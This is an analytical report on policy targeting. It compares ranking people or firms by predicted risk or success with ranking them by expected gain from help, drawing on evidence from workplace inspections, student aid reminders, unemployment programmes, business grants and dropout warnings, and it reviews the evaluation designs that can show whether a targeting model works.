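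The rankings probably performed alike because an inspection prevents more injuries where more would otherwise occur. Part of the improvement over OSHA's method may come from using injury counts instead of rates. Suppose a warehouse with 50 workers has 12 serious injuries per 100 workers a year, and a factory with 500 workers has eight. OSHA's lists would put the warehouse first, but a 9% cut in injuries would prevent about half an injury a year at the warehouse and 3.6 at the factory. If larger sites take longer to inspect, the advantage of using counts would be smaller per hour of an inspector's time.

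Johnson, Levine and Toffel, explaining their findings to a general audience in The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, add that a poor record does not guarantee that a workplace is dangerous today. A model that predicts current injuries corrects for this without estimating any effects.

These estimates assume that changing the list wouldn't change how uninspected employers behave. Johnson and colleagues checked this by comparing workplaces just above and just below the cut-offs for the lists. Those just above were about 30 percentage points more likely to be inspected within two years. But among workplaces that OSHA didn't select, those just above the cut-off later had no fewer injuries than those just below. Unlike Colombia's poverty scores, reported injury rates also didn't bunch under the cut-offs. OSHA changed its cut-offs most years and applied them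 to injury rates from two years earlier, so employers would have struggled to aim just below them.

An updated version of the programme still relies mainly on reported injury rates (Fisher Phillips, *OSHA's Updated Site-Specific Targeting Inspection Plan Just Took Effect*).

### Reminders to renew student aid

Students in the United States must renew their applications for federal financial aid every year. In 2017 and 2018, the City University of New York and ideas42, a behavioural science organisation, sent randomly chosen community college students extra texts and emails reminding them to do so. The trials covered more than 53,000 students, some of them in both years. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2024), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, report that the reminders raised the share who applied by the June deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018.

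Athey and colleagues then asked which students the university should have reminded if it could remind only half of them. They used the 2017 trial, in which half of 25,167 students received reminders.

| Rule for choosing half of the students | Share of the benefit of reminding everyone |
|---|---|
| Least likely to apply without a reminder | Less than a third |
| Chosen at random | Half |
| Largest gain, estimated directly from students' characteristics | 68% |
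| Largest gain, estimated from the chance of applying without a reminder | About 75% |

The risk ranking did much worse than a lottery. Reminding the students who were most likely to apply without a reminder worked well. Athey and colleagues think a text message is too weak to persuade someone who is far from applying but can prompt someone who is already close. Students who had already dropped out when the reminders went out also responded less.

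The most successful rule assumes that a reminder multiplies every student's odds of applying (the chance that they apply divided by the chance that they don't) by the same amount. Multiplying the odds by 1.3 raises a 37% chance to about 43%, an increase roughly equal to the average effect in 2017. It raises a 50% chance by 6.5 points, but a 5% chance by only 1.4 points and a 90% chance by 2.1. The rule therefore gives priority to students whose chance of applying is near 50%.

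Reminders are so cheap that a university would normally send them to everybody. The experiment is more useful as a warning to agencies with expensive programmes, because many of them would have chosen the risk ranking without a trial.

### Estimating the gain

The gain from a reminder is a treatment effect. Because a lottery decided who got reminders, analysts estimate the gain for students with characteristics x by subtracting the application rate among those not reminded from the rate among those reminded.

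Few students share exactly the same characteristics, so Athey and colleagues used a causal forest. The algorithm draws thousands of random samples of students and repeatedly splits each sample into groups, choosing the splits that make the effect of reminders differ most between groups. To estimate one student's gain, it compares reminded and unreminded students, giving more weight to those who are often grouped with that student.

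The trial also let Athey and colleagues test rules that nobody had used. Among the students a rule would have chosen, they measured the application rate of those who had received reminders. Among the rest, they measured the application rate of those who had not. They combined the two rates to estimate the overall rate the rule would have produced. They scored each student with a model trained on other students.

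Gains are harder to estimate than risks. Suppose half of 200 similar students are reminded and about 40% apply. The estimated chance of applying without a reminder, based on the 100 students who didn't get one, has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The gain is the difference between two such estimates, so its margin of error is about 14 points, although the gain itself is only about six. Even if all 25,167 students are split into two groups, the difference between the groups' gains has a margin of error of about 2.4 points. The real difference between students with high and low estimated gains was only three to five points.

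The causal forest overstated these differences. When its estimates for two groups were 10 points apart, the true gains were typically 5.5 to 8 points apart. This is why the simpler rule did better. It used machine learning only to predict the chance of applying without a reminder, which is easier to predict, and used a single number for the reminder's effect. In simulations by Athey and colleagues, the forest did best when gains varied widely, and the simpler method did best when gains varied little or the sample was smaller.

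Agencies can also check predictions of risk against what happens to the people or workplaces they leave alone. Johnson and colleagues found that their predictions explained 68% of the variation in injuries among uninspected workplaces that the model had not seen. They could not run the same check on predicted gains, because no workplace can be observed both with and without an inspection at the same time. An agency can test predicted gains only as group averages, and only with a trial or something close to one.

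### One unemployment score, two policies

Employment offices in several countries score people who have just lost their jobs by their risk of long-term unemployment. *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions* (Zezulka and Genin, 2024) compares two ways of using such a score. In Flanders, Belgium, caseworkers contact the people at the highest risk first. Austria planned to concentrate support on people with middling job prospects and give less to those with very good or very bad prospects, on the grounds that expensive programmes would make little difference to either group.

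Who benefits from a high score depends on the policy. Austria's model lowered the predicted chance of finding work for women with caring responsibilities, but not for men with them. A woman with a lower predicted chance would get help sooner under the Flemish policy but could lose it under the Austrian one.

The Austrian policy relies on an assumption about gains, similar to the one that worked for student reminders. Zezulka and Genin tested it in a simulation using Swiss records of people unemployed in 2003. They estimated how six kinds of programme affected the chance of still being out of work a year later. Vocational and computer courses lowered that chance by about 11 percentage points, while job-search programmes raised it by about three. They then assigned the available places in the order each policy would use.

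When each person in the simulation was sent to the best programme that still had places, long-term unemployment was 38.6% under both policies, so leaving out the people at the highest risk brought no gain in efficiency. The gap between women and men was 3.2 points under the Flemish policy and 3.4 under the Austrian one, compared with 3.9 in the records. Matching people to programmes made much more difference than the order in which they were assigned. It lowered long-term unemployment by about 1.5 points compared with assigning programmes at random, and by about 3.7 points with five times as many places.

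The simulation also tested scores adjusted to treat men and women equally. When the model had to identify the same share of the future long-term unemployed in each sex, the gap was 4.1 points, slightly wider than before. Women's risk really was higher, and the adjustment gave some of them lower priority for effective courses.

These results are weaker evidence than a trial would provide. Caseworkers chose the programmes, so the estimates are right only if the files record everything that influenced both their choices and people's job prospects. The simulation assumes that courses would work as well with five times as many people, but a course that mainly helps its graduates beat other applicants would work less well. The simulation also probably exaggerates the benefit of matching, because it does not account for errors in the estimated effects.

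### The case for helping the worst-off

An agency may still choose people at the highest risk, even if it knows others would gain more. Liu and colleagues argue that this can be a reasonable moral choice, but that officials should defend it as one and not assume that it is also efficient. How much benefit is lost depends on how risk and gain are related. In workplace safety, ranking by risk lost almost none. In a US programme that required unemployed people with high scores to use employment services, research described by Liu and colleagues found that predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. There, a risk ranking would do about as much good as a lottery but would help people in greater need. With the student reminders, it would have done less good than a lottery.

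The state can make the choice explicit by multiplying each person's expected gain by a weight for how badly off they are. In the rent example, if grants can't clear the largest debts, the city can prevent five evictions in the high-risk group or 25 in the medium-risk group. It should choose the high-risk group only if it thinks preventing an eviction there is worth more than five times as much. That could be defensible if evicted high-risk families would end up on the street and medium-risk families would move in with relatives, a difference that eviction records don't show.

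Tenants at the highest risk may also gain little because they need different help. A larger grant or a debt adviser might work where a small grant fails. Ranking by gain alone would steer the city away from these tenants without prompting it to look for something better.

Need can also be hard to measure. Many American cities ranked homeless people for housing with a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT. Liu and colleagues report that evaluations found it might miss some people's full vulnerability, and that its developer said cities should phase it out.

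Ranking people by expected gain can also raise fairness problems. In Cook County, Illinois, Liu and colleagues estimated how much supervised release before trial reduced missed court dates. The estimated effect was larger on average for white defendants than for Black or Hispanic defendants, so a gain ranking could give white defendants more of the places. Whether that favours them depends on whether they would otherwise have been jailed or released without supervision.

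### Better predictions or more places

If a government does decide to help the worst-off, it can reach more of them by improving its predictions or by making room for more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare the two with a measure they call the prediction-access ratio:

ratio = extra worst-off people found by expanding capacity ÷ extra worst-off people found by improving prediction

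Suppose the government wants to find the worst-off fifth of a population and can assess a fifth of it. Its model explains 25% of the variation in outcomes (an R² of 0.25). If both outcomes and the model's errors follow bell curves, the formula in the paper implies that the government finds about 44% of the people it is looking for. Assessing 30% of the population would increase this to about 58%, while raising R² to 0.35 would increase it to only about 49%. The gain from expanding capacity is about 2.5 times the gain from improving the model, so the government should expand capacity unless doing so costs more than about 2.5 times as much.

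Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that a small increase in capacity helps at least as much as an equal increase in R² when R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the target group is between 3% and 50% of the population, and the agency has no more places than there are people in that group. Many public programmes meet these conditions. Capacity matters most when places are very scarce. Better prediction matters more when the model explains almost nothing, because even a crude model is better than a lottery, or when the model is nearly perfect and there are just enough places for everyone in need.

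They checked these results on the records of about 275,000 German jobseekers. They trained their model on people who became unemployed in 2010 and 2011 and tested it on people who became unemployed in 2015. It explained 15% of the variation in how long people were out of work, which is typical for this kind of prediction. Assessing 10% of jobseekers found 28% of those who would be unemployed for more than a year, and assessing 25% found 56%. Finding three-quarters of them would require assessing about 40% of jobseekers, although only about 15% of jobseekers were unemployed for that long.

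A much simpler model, a decision tree that fits on one page, found only 1–8% fewer of them. An agency could make up the difference by assessing somewhat more people, and its caseworkers could see how the tree reached its answer.

Some programmes may not need to score each person. *Who Pays the RENT?* (2025) cites research in which predicting individual students' risk of dropping out of school produced no better results than targeting at a broader level. Its own analysis found that even in St. Louis, a highly segregated city, risk varied enough to make targeting individuals valuable.

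The prediction-access ratio is based on how many people are found, not how many are helped, so it is a good guide to spending only if the agency has something useful to offer them. Using it also means assuming that selecting someone by mistake does no harm. That is reasonable for an offer of job training, but not for a tax audit or a child abuse investigation, where adding places also brings in more people who have done nothing wrong.

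## Should business support go to the firms most likely to succeed?

A city that gives rent grants to the tenants at highest risk can at least argue that it is helping the people in greatest need, but agencies that support businesses usually rank the firms with the best prospects first. These agencies offer grants, cheap loans, advice and training, or loan guarantees, which are promises to repay a bank if the firm can't.

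Agencies judge those prospects in different ways. *Aim Better with Machine Learning* (Kim and Hwang) reports that South Korea's credit programmes assess an applicant's technology, business plan and managers, but not whether a private bank would lend to the firm anyway. In Iraq, the International Organization for Migration (IOM), an intergovernmental body, runs an Enterprise Development Fund (EDF) for small businesses. *Predictors of Business Success among EDF Recipients in Iraq* (Martin and Caflisch, 2025) reports that the fund's staff divide the grant by the number of workers the owner promises to hire, and that the average is $3,700 per promised job. Neither method includes an estimate of how the firm would do without support.

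### Success and additionality

Additionality is the part of a supported firm's success that would not have happened without the support. In *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship*, McKenzie (2017) explains that theory predicts no additionality when a firm can already borrow as much as it wants. Such a firm has already bought every machine and hired every worker that pays for itself, so a grant makes its owner richer but does not increase what the firm produces. If the agency pays in instalments that depend on hiring, the firm may take on staff until the last instalment and then let them go.

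Suppose an agency has 100 grants of $10,000 and receives 100 applications from each of two types of firm.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that succeed with a grant | 80 | 50 |
| Firms that succeed without a grant | 78 | 30 |
| Extra successes from 100 grants | 2 | 20 |
| Cost per successful firm | $12,500 | $20,000 |
| Cost per extra success | $500,000 | $50,000 |

A model trained on past recipients can learn only the top row, so it ranks type A first. Its forecast of 80 successes will be right, and the agency will report a low cost per successful firm. But 108 of the 200 applicants would succeed without any funding, compared with 110 if the agency funds type A and 128 if it funds type B. A model trained on unsupported firms would learn only the second row and still rank type A first. To see which type gains more from support, the agency needs outcomes for similar firms with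 and without it.

A private investor would be right to back type A, because she takes a share of the profits whether or not her money caused them. McKenzie and Sansone make the same distinction in *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard* and conclude that predictions of success are usually the wrong basis for allocating public money. They accept that such predictions may be useful for initial screening, and that a government may care about backing a future flagship company.

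### Nigeria's YouWiN! competition

Predicting which firms will succeed is also difficult. In 2011 Nigeria's government launched YouWiN!, a business plan competition for people aged 40 or under, and 23,844 applied. Markers selected 6,000 for a four-day course, and about 4,500 then submitted full plans. Twenty judges with local business expertise scored the plans on ten criteria, spending 30 to 45 minutes on each plan. The organisers gave 480 awards to top-scoring applicants and drew another 720 winners by lot from the remaining semi-finalists. Winners received almost $50,000 on average.

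McKenzie and Sansone compared the judges' scores with the outcomes of about 2,100 applicants three years later. Among applicants who won nothing, those with higher scores were no more likely to be running a business, and their businesses had no more workers, sales or profits. Among winners, the scores had a weak relationship with employment and none with the other outcomes.

Models did little better. McKenzie and Sansone trained them on 80% of the applicants and tested them on the rest. Among non-winners, giving the same answer for everyone correctly predicted whether a person would be in business about 58.8% of the time. Three machine-learning methods that could draw on 566 predictors were right 60% to 66% of the time, and a single puzzle test of abstract reasoning was right 67.1% of the time.

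Predicting which firms would be in the top tenth by employment or profit was even harder. McKenzie and Sansone used each method to pick a tenth of the firms. The firms picked using judges' scores included 13% to 16% of the true top tenth, and those picked using the models typically included about 20%, compared with 10% expected from random choice. Each test group had only about 21 top firms, so the models' advantage over chance was about two firms.

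McKenzie and Sansone considered several reasons why the judges and the models didn't predict better. The judges couldn't see applicants' age or sex, but models without that information still beat them. Adding the last 10 to 20 percent of the training data barely improved the models, though data on millions of firms might. The remaining explanation is that much of what determines whether a young firm succeeds happens after it applies.

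### Who gained from the grants

The organisers had told the judges to look for firms likely to succeed, not for those a grant would help most. McKenzie measured the gain from a grant by comparing 729 semi-finalists whom the lottery had chosen for grants with 1,112 it had not chosen.

| Three years after applying | People starting a business | People with an existing business |
|---|---|---|
| Extra share in business because of the grant | 37 points | 20 points |
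| Share with ten or more workers, without a grant | 11% | 17% |
| Extra share with ten or more workers because of the grant | 23 points | 21 points |

These effects are large, so the support was not wasted on firms that would have grown anyway. The American Economic Association, in its summary of the trial, puts the cost at $8,538 per job created. The surveys reached 87% of winners and 81% of losers. McKenzie still found that the grants raised the share in business and the share with more than ten employees when he assumed that every missing winner had closed and every missing loser was still trading. The effects were smaller but still present after five years, during a recession.

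The trial shows that the grants worked, but not that the selection did. By the third year, the gain from a grant was not significantly related to the judges' score. In the first year, higher-scored applicants with new businesses had, if anything, gained less. Among semi-finalists, the scores did not predict which firms would do best or which a grant would help most. The organisers also favoured existing businesses throughout, reasoning that their owners had at least got started. Without a grant, those owners were more likely than new applicants to have ten workers, but grants did more to increase new applicants' chances of being in business at all.

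After three years, 93.6% of winners were in business, compared with 58.4% of non-winners, which leaves little room for a success model to be useful. A grant can add at most 20 points for a group with an 80% chance of being in business without one, but could add more than 50 for a group with a 40% chance. Among non-winners, women and people with low scores on the ability tests were less likely to be in business. Among winners, neither of the economists' sets of characteristics reliably predicted who would be in business. An agency might have improved survival more, though not necessarily profits, by choosing the applicants a success model ranked lowest.

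A lottery in Tunisia also suggests that the firms most likely to succeed may not gain the most from support. Ali, De Giorgi and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Market-Access Subsidies Do?*, studied a government programme that refunded half of firms' spending on trade fairs, marketing and offices abroad, up to $50,000. Among 487 firms, winning the right to a refund raised exports by about 27%. All of the increase came from firms outside the special customs category for businesses that produce wholly for export. A model trained to predict exports would probably have ranked the wholly exporting firms first. But firms that already held a quality certificate gained more than others, so some signs of strength were associated with larger gains.

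### Three models proposed for choosing firms

Researchers have nevertheless proposed models for choosing firms in South Korea, Italy and Iraq. The models differ most in their labels.

| Country and support | Label | Main test | Evidence on additionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea: loans and guarantees | Sales growth in the next year | Predictions for the following year's firms | Comparison with similar unsupported firms, not causal |
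| Italy: loan guarantees | Firm is creditworthy and short of credit | Effect of past guarantees on firms the model would choose | Yes, for access to credit |
| Iraq: grants | Profit rose; hiring target met | Predictions for held-out recipients | None |

Kim and Hwang trained random forests to predict the growth of start-ups up to six years old, using companies' accounts and government records of support. The models explained only 9% of the variation in individual firms' growth, but they distinguished faster-growing groups of firms from slower-growing ones well. Kim and Hwang suggest lending to the 30% of applicants with the highest predicted growth. Between 2011 and 2015, such firms grew much faster than the others, whether or not they had received government credit.

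| Average sales growth | Top 30% by prediction | Other 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that received government credit | 27.9% | −0.8% |
| Similar firms that did not | 25.3% | −0.1% |
| Difference | +2.6 points | −0.7 points |

The gap between the top and bottom groups is about 29 points among supported firms and 25 points among unsupported ones, so most of it would exist without the programme. An agency could lend to the firms the model selects, make no difference to them, and still report sales growth of about 25%. The Korean ministry responsible uses sales growth as its main performance indicator for these programmes, so using the model would improve the ministry's results even if it had no other benefit.

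The differences in the bottom row would favour the model if credit had caused them, but they vary from year to year. Supported firms in the top group grew more slowly than unsupported ones in 2011 and 2012, and eight or nine points faster in 2014 and 2015. Kim and Hwang decline to draw causal conclusions, because recipients may differ from other firms in ways the records omit. Yet they say that loans to the bottom 70% failed to help those firms grow, which goes too far. A loan has helped a firm a good deal if sales that would have fallen 15% without it stayed level.

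Kim and Hwang's theoretical case for the model assumes that fast-growing firms are also the ones most short of credit. They suggest checking a firm's size and age as well, since small, young firms have less collateral and a shorter credit history. Among firms with high predicted growth, six-year-old recipients grew by 12.2%, while firms of the same age without support grew by 16.9%. Kim and Hwang take this as an indirect sign that older firms need government credit less.

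The Italian model's label comes closer to measuring additionality. An agency that offers loans or guarantees has to consider the chance of failure because it pays for defaults. Suppose the 100 grants in the earlier example were loans of $10,000, and firms that failed repaid nothing. Lending to type B instead of type A would add 18 successes but also 30 defaults, so each added success would cost almost $17,000. Andini, Boldrini and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning in the service of policy targeting*, therefore look for firms that are both creditworthy and short of credit. A creditworthy firm will probably repay, and a firm that banks are turning away probably wouldn't get the loan without a guarantee, so the label gives some information about both potential outcomes. Most schemes only exclude firms with poor credit.

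In a column for the economics website VoxEU, members of the team describe testing the model on firms that had already received guarantees. Bank lending to the firms the model would have chosen grew faster afterwards, but that comparison alone has the same weakness as the Korean one. The team then used a regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off, and found that guarantees increased credit more for the model's targets. This is the best evidence on additionality for any of the three models, although it applies most directly to firms near the cut-off, and a firm that borrows more doesn't necessarily produce more or hire more people. The model would also have given priority to southern Italy, which the recession hit harder, whereas the existing rule favoured the north.

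Martin and Caflisch trained their model on 1,628 Iraqi businesses that had all received grants. The two labels, recorded a year after the grant, were whether profit in the firm's best month had risen and whether the owner had hired as many workers as promised. On 543 held-out firms, a random forest was right 84% of the time about profits and 83% about hiring. About half of the firms succeeded on each measure, so guessing would be right about half the time.

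This accuracy is surprisingly high compared with Nigeria's, and there is reason in the report to doubt it. A chart used to choose the random forest's settings shows error rates of roughly 40% or more on firms left out of training, but the results give rates of about 14% to 17%, so the two can't describe the same model. If the chart is right, the random forest was only about as accurate as the simpler method Martin and Caflisch rejected, which was right 57% of the time about profits and 67% about hiring.

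Even the higher accuracy wouldn't show whether the grants caused the firms' success, because the data include no firm without a grant. A business that had a bad year before applying will often see its profits recover on its own, and the model would count that as success. Owners also negotiate their hiring targets with IOM staff, so those who promise fewer jobs can meet their targets more easily. IOM's figure of $3,700 per promised job isn't comparable with the Nigerian cost of $8,538, because about half of the Iraqi firms missed their targets and some of the others would have hired those workers anyway. Martin and Caflisch call their analysis "purely correlational" and recommend a pilot.

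None of the work on these three models reports a trial in which officials used the model to choose firms. The Nigerian and Tunisian lotteries are trials of the support itself.

### How support trains the next model

Once an agency uses a success model, its own support can make the model look right. Suppose that type B firms are equally common in a port and an inland town, and that officials fund 100 firms in the port because they know it better. A year later, 50 of the port firms have succeeded, compared with 30 of 100 inland firms. A model trained on all 200 firms will rate port firms higher, so the agency will fund the port again, and each year's results will appear to confirm the choice. Adding grant status to the training data won't help, because every port firm had a grant and no inland firm did. Training only on recipients brings back the problem of selective labels.

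The amount of support, like the choice of firms, can change the outcome being predicted. In YouWiN!, winners with higher scores also received larger grants, and extra capital lets a firm hire more people. The judges' scores predicted how many workers a winner would have, but McKenzie and Sansone found that the relationship weakened and lost statistical significance once they accounted for grant size. The scores may therefore have predicted employment partly because higher-scoring winners received more money. The organisers also withheld the last two instalments until a firm had met sales and staffing targets. The staffing targets averaged 3.7 workers for the first of these instalments and 5.5 for the second.

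In Iraq, grant size was the random forest's most important predictor of rising profits. If IOM ranked applicants with such a model, it would tend to favour firms for which its staff already planned a large grant. Martin and Caflisch suggest that models could help set the best grant for each business, but the data can't support that use yet because staff may have given more money to businesses they expected to do well. The model can't separate the effect of the cash from the staff's judgement.

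### What entrepreneurs know about one another

Other business owners may know things that application forms and accounts leave out. The Ghana Enterprises Agency offers firms with 6 to 30 employees grants, management consulting and networking, and researchers are running a randomised trial of the programme with 1,000 firms. *Embedding peer interactions in business support programmes* (Awadey, Boudreau and Davies, 2026) describes a second experiment within the programme, which tests whether participants can predict who would gain most from the support.

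The programme first gave entrepreneurs four days of training in groups of 10 to 20. About seven months later, 333 of them met in groups of six for 20-minute conversations, then ranked the others in their group and predicted how each would perform and how much each would gain from support. Only about 14% of the pairs had known each other before the programme. Even so, the rankings matched the facts closely. Higher-ranked entrepreneurs had more schooling, larger businesses and higher profits.

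All of those are facts about the present, which the Nigerian judges also had plenty of. Entrepreneurs may also give different answers if they know that a grant depends on them, since they could gain if a rival loses. Awadey and colleagues are therefore comparing predictions made with and without money at stake, and testing ways to encourage honest answers. As of March 2026 they had not reported whether the predictions were right, because the follow-up surveys that will show which firms gained were still to come.

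## Which evaluation designs can show that a targeting model works?

Nigeria's lottery showed that business grants worked, but not that the judges had picked the firms that would gain most. Colorado's trial showed that children fared better when social workers could see a risk score, but not how much an investigation protects a child. An evaluator of a targeting model has three separate questions to answer:

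- Does the action work? An audit, a grant or a visit may change nothing, whoever gets it.
- Does showing staff the score change their decisions, and do people fare better as a result?
- Does one way of choosing cases give better results than another, such as the model against experienced staff?

If a job course helps everyone who takes it by the same amount, the course works, but no way of choosing people is better than any other. If the course helps only some people, a model might identify them perfectly, but giving staff its scores achieves nothing if they never look at them.

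| Design | What the evaluator compares | Question | Main assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomise the action | Similar cases with and without the action | Does the action work? | Acting on one case doesn't affect another | The agency exempts the cases it worries about most |
| Randomise access to the score | Cases that staff handle with and without the score | Does the score help staff? | Staff without the score learn nothing from it | Staff ignore the score |
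| Randomise between selection rules | Results from the cases each rule picks | Does one rule beat another? | Staff work equally hard on both sets | Staff neglect cases they didn't choose |
| Lottery among tied scores | People with the same score, some drawn by lot | Does the action work at that score? | People with other scores respond alike, if the agency wants to generalise | Too few ties |
| Regression discontinuity | Cases just above and just below a cut-off | Does the action work near the cut-off? | Nobody can choose a side, and nothing else changes there | People manipulate their scores |
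| Staggered roll-out | Offices that have started with offices that haven't | Does introducing the model help? | Both sets of offices would otherwise have followed the same trend | Other reforms arrive with the model |
| Lenient and strict caseworkers | Similar people who happen to get different caseworkers | Does the action work for borderline cases? | The caseworkers differ only in how readily they act | Strict caseworkers also differ in other ways |

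### Kentucky's lottery among tied scores

The most direct way to find out whether an action works is to randomise who receives it. If the trial includes people with both low and high scores, evaluators can also use it to compare selection rules, as Athey and colleagues did with the student reminders. But officials often object to a lottery that may deny help to the people who seem to need it most.

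Kentucky got round this objection by using a lottery to break ties. In 1993 the United States set up a programme that uses a score to pick newly unemployed people for compulsory help with finding a job. *Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective than the Services Themselves?* (Black, Smith and colleagues, 2003) describes how a model in Kentucky estimated the share of their benefits that people would use up and converted it into a score from 1 to 20. Each local office took claimants from the highest score downwards until it ran out of places. If ten people had the next score and only seven places remained, a lottery chose seven and exempted three.

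There were 286 of these lotteries between October 1994 and June 1996, usually with only a handful of people in each. They called in 1,236 people and exempted 745. Those called in drew benefits for about 2.2 fewer weeks than those exempted and earned about $1,050 more in the following year. The programme cost the benefits system roughly $12 a person, or $22 with set-up costs.

The figure of 2.2 weeks is probably too high. Benefit payments fell by $143, less than the average weekly payment of $168, and that fall was not significant at the 5% level. Black, Smith and colleagues found that for some people who claimed a second time, the records were updated with the amount paid but not the number of weeks.

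The letter announcing the services seems to have had more effect than the services themselves. About 13% of those called in stopped claiming after the first two weeks, compared with 4% of those exempted. Most of those who stopped after being called in did so before receiving any services. An agency that credited its workshops with the whole effect might spend more on workshops when a cheaper letter would be enough.

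The lotteries could also be used to test the score. Because some offices were busier than others, ties occurred at scores from 6 to 19, a range that a single statewide cut-off would not have produced. If the programme helped people with long predicted claims most, its effect should have grown with the score.

| Score | Fall in weeks on benefits |
|---|---|
| 6 to 13 | 2.2 |
| 14 to 15 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 3.1 |
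| 17 to 19 | 1.9 |

It didn't, although each estimate has a margin of error of about two weeks, so a modest trend could be hidden.

Tied scores are rare, and the people in the lotteries were only 2.6% of those the programme called in. Black, Smith and colleagues (2002), in the working paper of the same title, warn that such a design does not directly measure the effect on everyone treated. They found that the effect varied widely between people and was probably largest for those who would otherwise have claimed for a moderate time. An evaluation of the Kentucky programme without random assignment found that time on benefits fell by 0.7 weeks and earnings did not rise. Black, Smith and colleagues see the difference from their own results as a sign that simple comparisons are unreliable. If the true fall was under a week, the two studies roughly agree on benefits and differ mainly on earnings.

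### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

When scores run to several decimal places, hardly any two people share one. Evaluators can then use a regression discontinuity, which compares people just above a cut-off with people just below it, because these groups are almost as alike as people with the same score.

Wisconsin launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. Each year the state estimates every middle school student's chance of graduating from high school on time, using more than 40 facts about the student and the school, including test scores, race and family income. It labels a student high-risk if the estimate, plus a margin of error of about three points, is below 78.5%. About 11% of students are labelled high-risk and 6% moderate-risk. High school counsellors use the labels when new students arrive. The state advises them to deal with high-risk students first, but it doesn't require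 this or specify what help to give.

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compares the risk scores of about 215,000 students with whether they graduated on time. Nearly 97% of low-risk students did, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and fewer than 70% of high-risk students. The scores rank students accurately, with an AUC of 0.80. Yet The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* reports that the system is wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicts that a student won't graduate on time. Both findings can be true because most high-risk students still graduate on time, even though they miss on-time graduation about ten times as often as low-risk students.

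The scores are less reliable for comparing students of different races. Among students who actually had an 80% chance of graduating, white students had scores of around 35% and non-white students close to 60%. A counsellor who started with the lowest scores would reach the white students first, although both groups needed help equally.

Perdomo and colleagues compared students within one percentage point of each cut-off to find out whether the labels helped anyone. For the 1,888 students near the line between moderate and high risk, the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 points (95% interval −2 to 11.6). For the 2,746 students near the line between low and moderate risk, the estimate is 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

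With so few students, the study was likely to detect an effect only if it was about ten points or more. That would be very large, since the gap between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles for graduation is five points. The estimate is consistent with a worthwhile effect as well as with none, although The Markup, which saw the research before publication, reported that the system had no effect on high-risk students.

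Any statewide gain would still be small. If the label raised every high-risk student's chance of graduating by five points, the state's graduation rate would rise by about half a point, or roughly 350 more graduates a year. At the top of the interval, the rate would rise by about 1.3 points.

A regression discontinuity works only if people can't choose their side of the cut-off. Lee and Lemieux (2009), in *Regression Discontinuity Designs in Economics*, explain that its validity depends on people's incentives. Colombia's poverty score would not meet this condition, because officials pushed families just under the line. Wisconsin's students had little chance of aiming for a score, since the state trains a new model every year. The method did very well in research that compared its estimates with those from randomised trials across 15 studies, according to *Regression Discontinuity Works* (2018),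 a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution.

Even a precise estimate would have measured the effect of the label, not the effect of the warning system. Schools could see the scores of students on both sides of the line, so the comparison can't show how either group would have fared without any scores. About two-thirds of districts looked at the scores each year, and Perdomo and colleagues included only those. What schools did with the scores also varied. One superintendent told The Markup that the state "just handed us the data". Middle schools in Racine once used the scores to choose students for a programme that sent disruptive students to a separate classroom. If some schools tutored high-risk students and others isolated them, the average effect could hide both a benefit and a harm.

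### Would school-level information do as well?

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed individual scores at all. They trained one model on everything the state knows about a student, and another only on facts about the student's school and district, such as size, budget and average test scores. Among 40,000 students not used in training, they looked at the 11% whom each model rated most at risk.

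| | Individual model | School-level model |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Attendance rate | 88% | 91% |
| Test scores, SDs below average | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Male | 63% | 52.5% |

The individual model found students at somewhat higher risk than the school-level model did. Perdomo and colleagues argue that the difference doesn't matter, because if help adds five percentage points to the chance of graduating for anyone not already almost certain to graduate, it does the same good in either group. The school-level model is also cheaper, easier to explain, and better suited to actions such as smaller classes, which schools can't provide to one student at a time. Five schools account for a tenth of the students in Wisconsin who leave without a diploma.

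The argument depends on every student gaining equally from help, which nobody has measured. If help prevented the same share of failures in each group, using the individual model would prevent about a fifth more of them, because 39% of the students it chose failed to graduate on time, compared with 32% of those chosen by the school-level model. If students closer to graduating respond better, as Perdomo and colleagues think plausible, the school-level model would do more good. A trial that randomly assigned districts to one rule or the other could settle this.

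Targeting by school also misses some struggling students in successful districts. The individual model gave about 10% of the test students less than a 90% chance of graduating, but the school-level model did not place them in its high-risk group. Perdomo and colleagues expect these students' schools to have more time for them, and they caution against applying the results to places unlike Wisconsin, such as New York City.

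### Recommendations that Swiss caseworkers ignored

In 2005 the Swiss government tried a system designed to predict gains rather than risks. It estimated how many months of stable work each jobseeker could expect in the next year after each type of programme. In one example, the estimates were 6.7 months with no programme for now, 6.1 with computer training and 2.7 with a job-search course. Caseworkers could choose any option.

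Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2009), in *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*, gave 146 randomly chosen caseworkers access to the predictions and withheld them from 137 others. They randomised caseworkers rather than jobseekers because a caseworker who saw predictions for some clients would probably apply the lessons to other clients. The trial covered about 35,000 jobseekers.

Caseworkers with access to the predictions opened them for only 37% of their jobseekers, and 15% of these caseworkers never opened any. The researchers also calculated predictions for the jobseekers of caseworkers without access, but kept these predictions hidden from everyone, so they could compare how often each group's choices matched the system's recommendations. Both groups chose the top recommendation for 12% of jobseekers and one of the statistically best options for 29%.

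Dividing the difference between the groups by 0.37 gives the effect on jobseekers whose predictions somebody read, if unread predictions affected nobody. Behncke and colleagues did a version of this calculation and still found no consistent effect on the choice of programme and no clear effect on employment.

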